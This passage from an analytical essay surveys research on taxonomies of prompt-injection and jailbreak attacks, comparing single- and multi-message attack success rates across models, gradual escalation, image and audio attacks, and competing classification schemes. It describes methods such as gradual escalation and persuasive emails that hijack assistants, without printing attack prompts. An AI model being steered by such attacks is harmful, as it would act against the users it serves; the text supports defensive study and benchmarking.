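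Attacks that build up over several messages are another difficulty. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for several messages. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and the rates for two other models rose by more than 54 percentage points. But three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better, so a model's score on single messages doesn't reliably predict its score on conversations. Settings also matter, since turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of longer attacks by almost 45 points.

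The Italian challenge had a similar result on a small scale. Gradual escalation, used without any other technique, succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%), compared with about 14% overall.

Images and sound are poorly covered too. Fang and colleagues tested only text. In Iyer and colleagues' grid, 61 of the 507 categories involve images or sound, and some of these are very broad. A single category for altered images contains 126 attacks, which suggests that researchers have not yet sorted them as finely as text attacks.

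Damianakis and Psounis reply that a classification of wording should not cover any of this. They treat delivery, the attacker's goal and the method of finding the text as separate axes, and record them alongside the class. New channels, such as an agent's memory or a tool's description, do not require new classes of wording.

Iyer and colleagues' grid has one column for persuasion and another for outside content. An email that uses persuasion to hijack an assistant belongs in both, but the grid allows only one. AgentDojo therefore appears only under outside content, although 89% of its templates use social engineering. Keeping the axes separate avoids this problem. But PIAtlas alone could not have revealed that benchmarks neglect attacks on availability, because its classes do not record goals. Testers need both kinds of label and need to check combinations of them, since a benchmark could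 include every class and every channel and still never test a disguised instruction in a document.

The reply works less well for conversations, where it implies that message order is part of delivery. Shuffling the messages of a gradual attack would leave each message's label unchanged, but the attack would probably stop working. The order is part of how the attacker built the attack, so a useful record would need a label for the whole sequence.

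If an image contains a written instruction, an annotator can read and classify it as usual. Damianakis and Psounis exclude attacks that instead change an image's pixels to affect the model, because these contain no words to classify.
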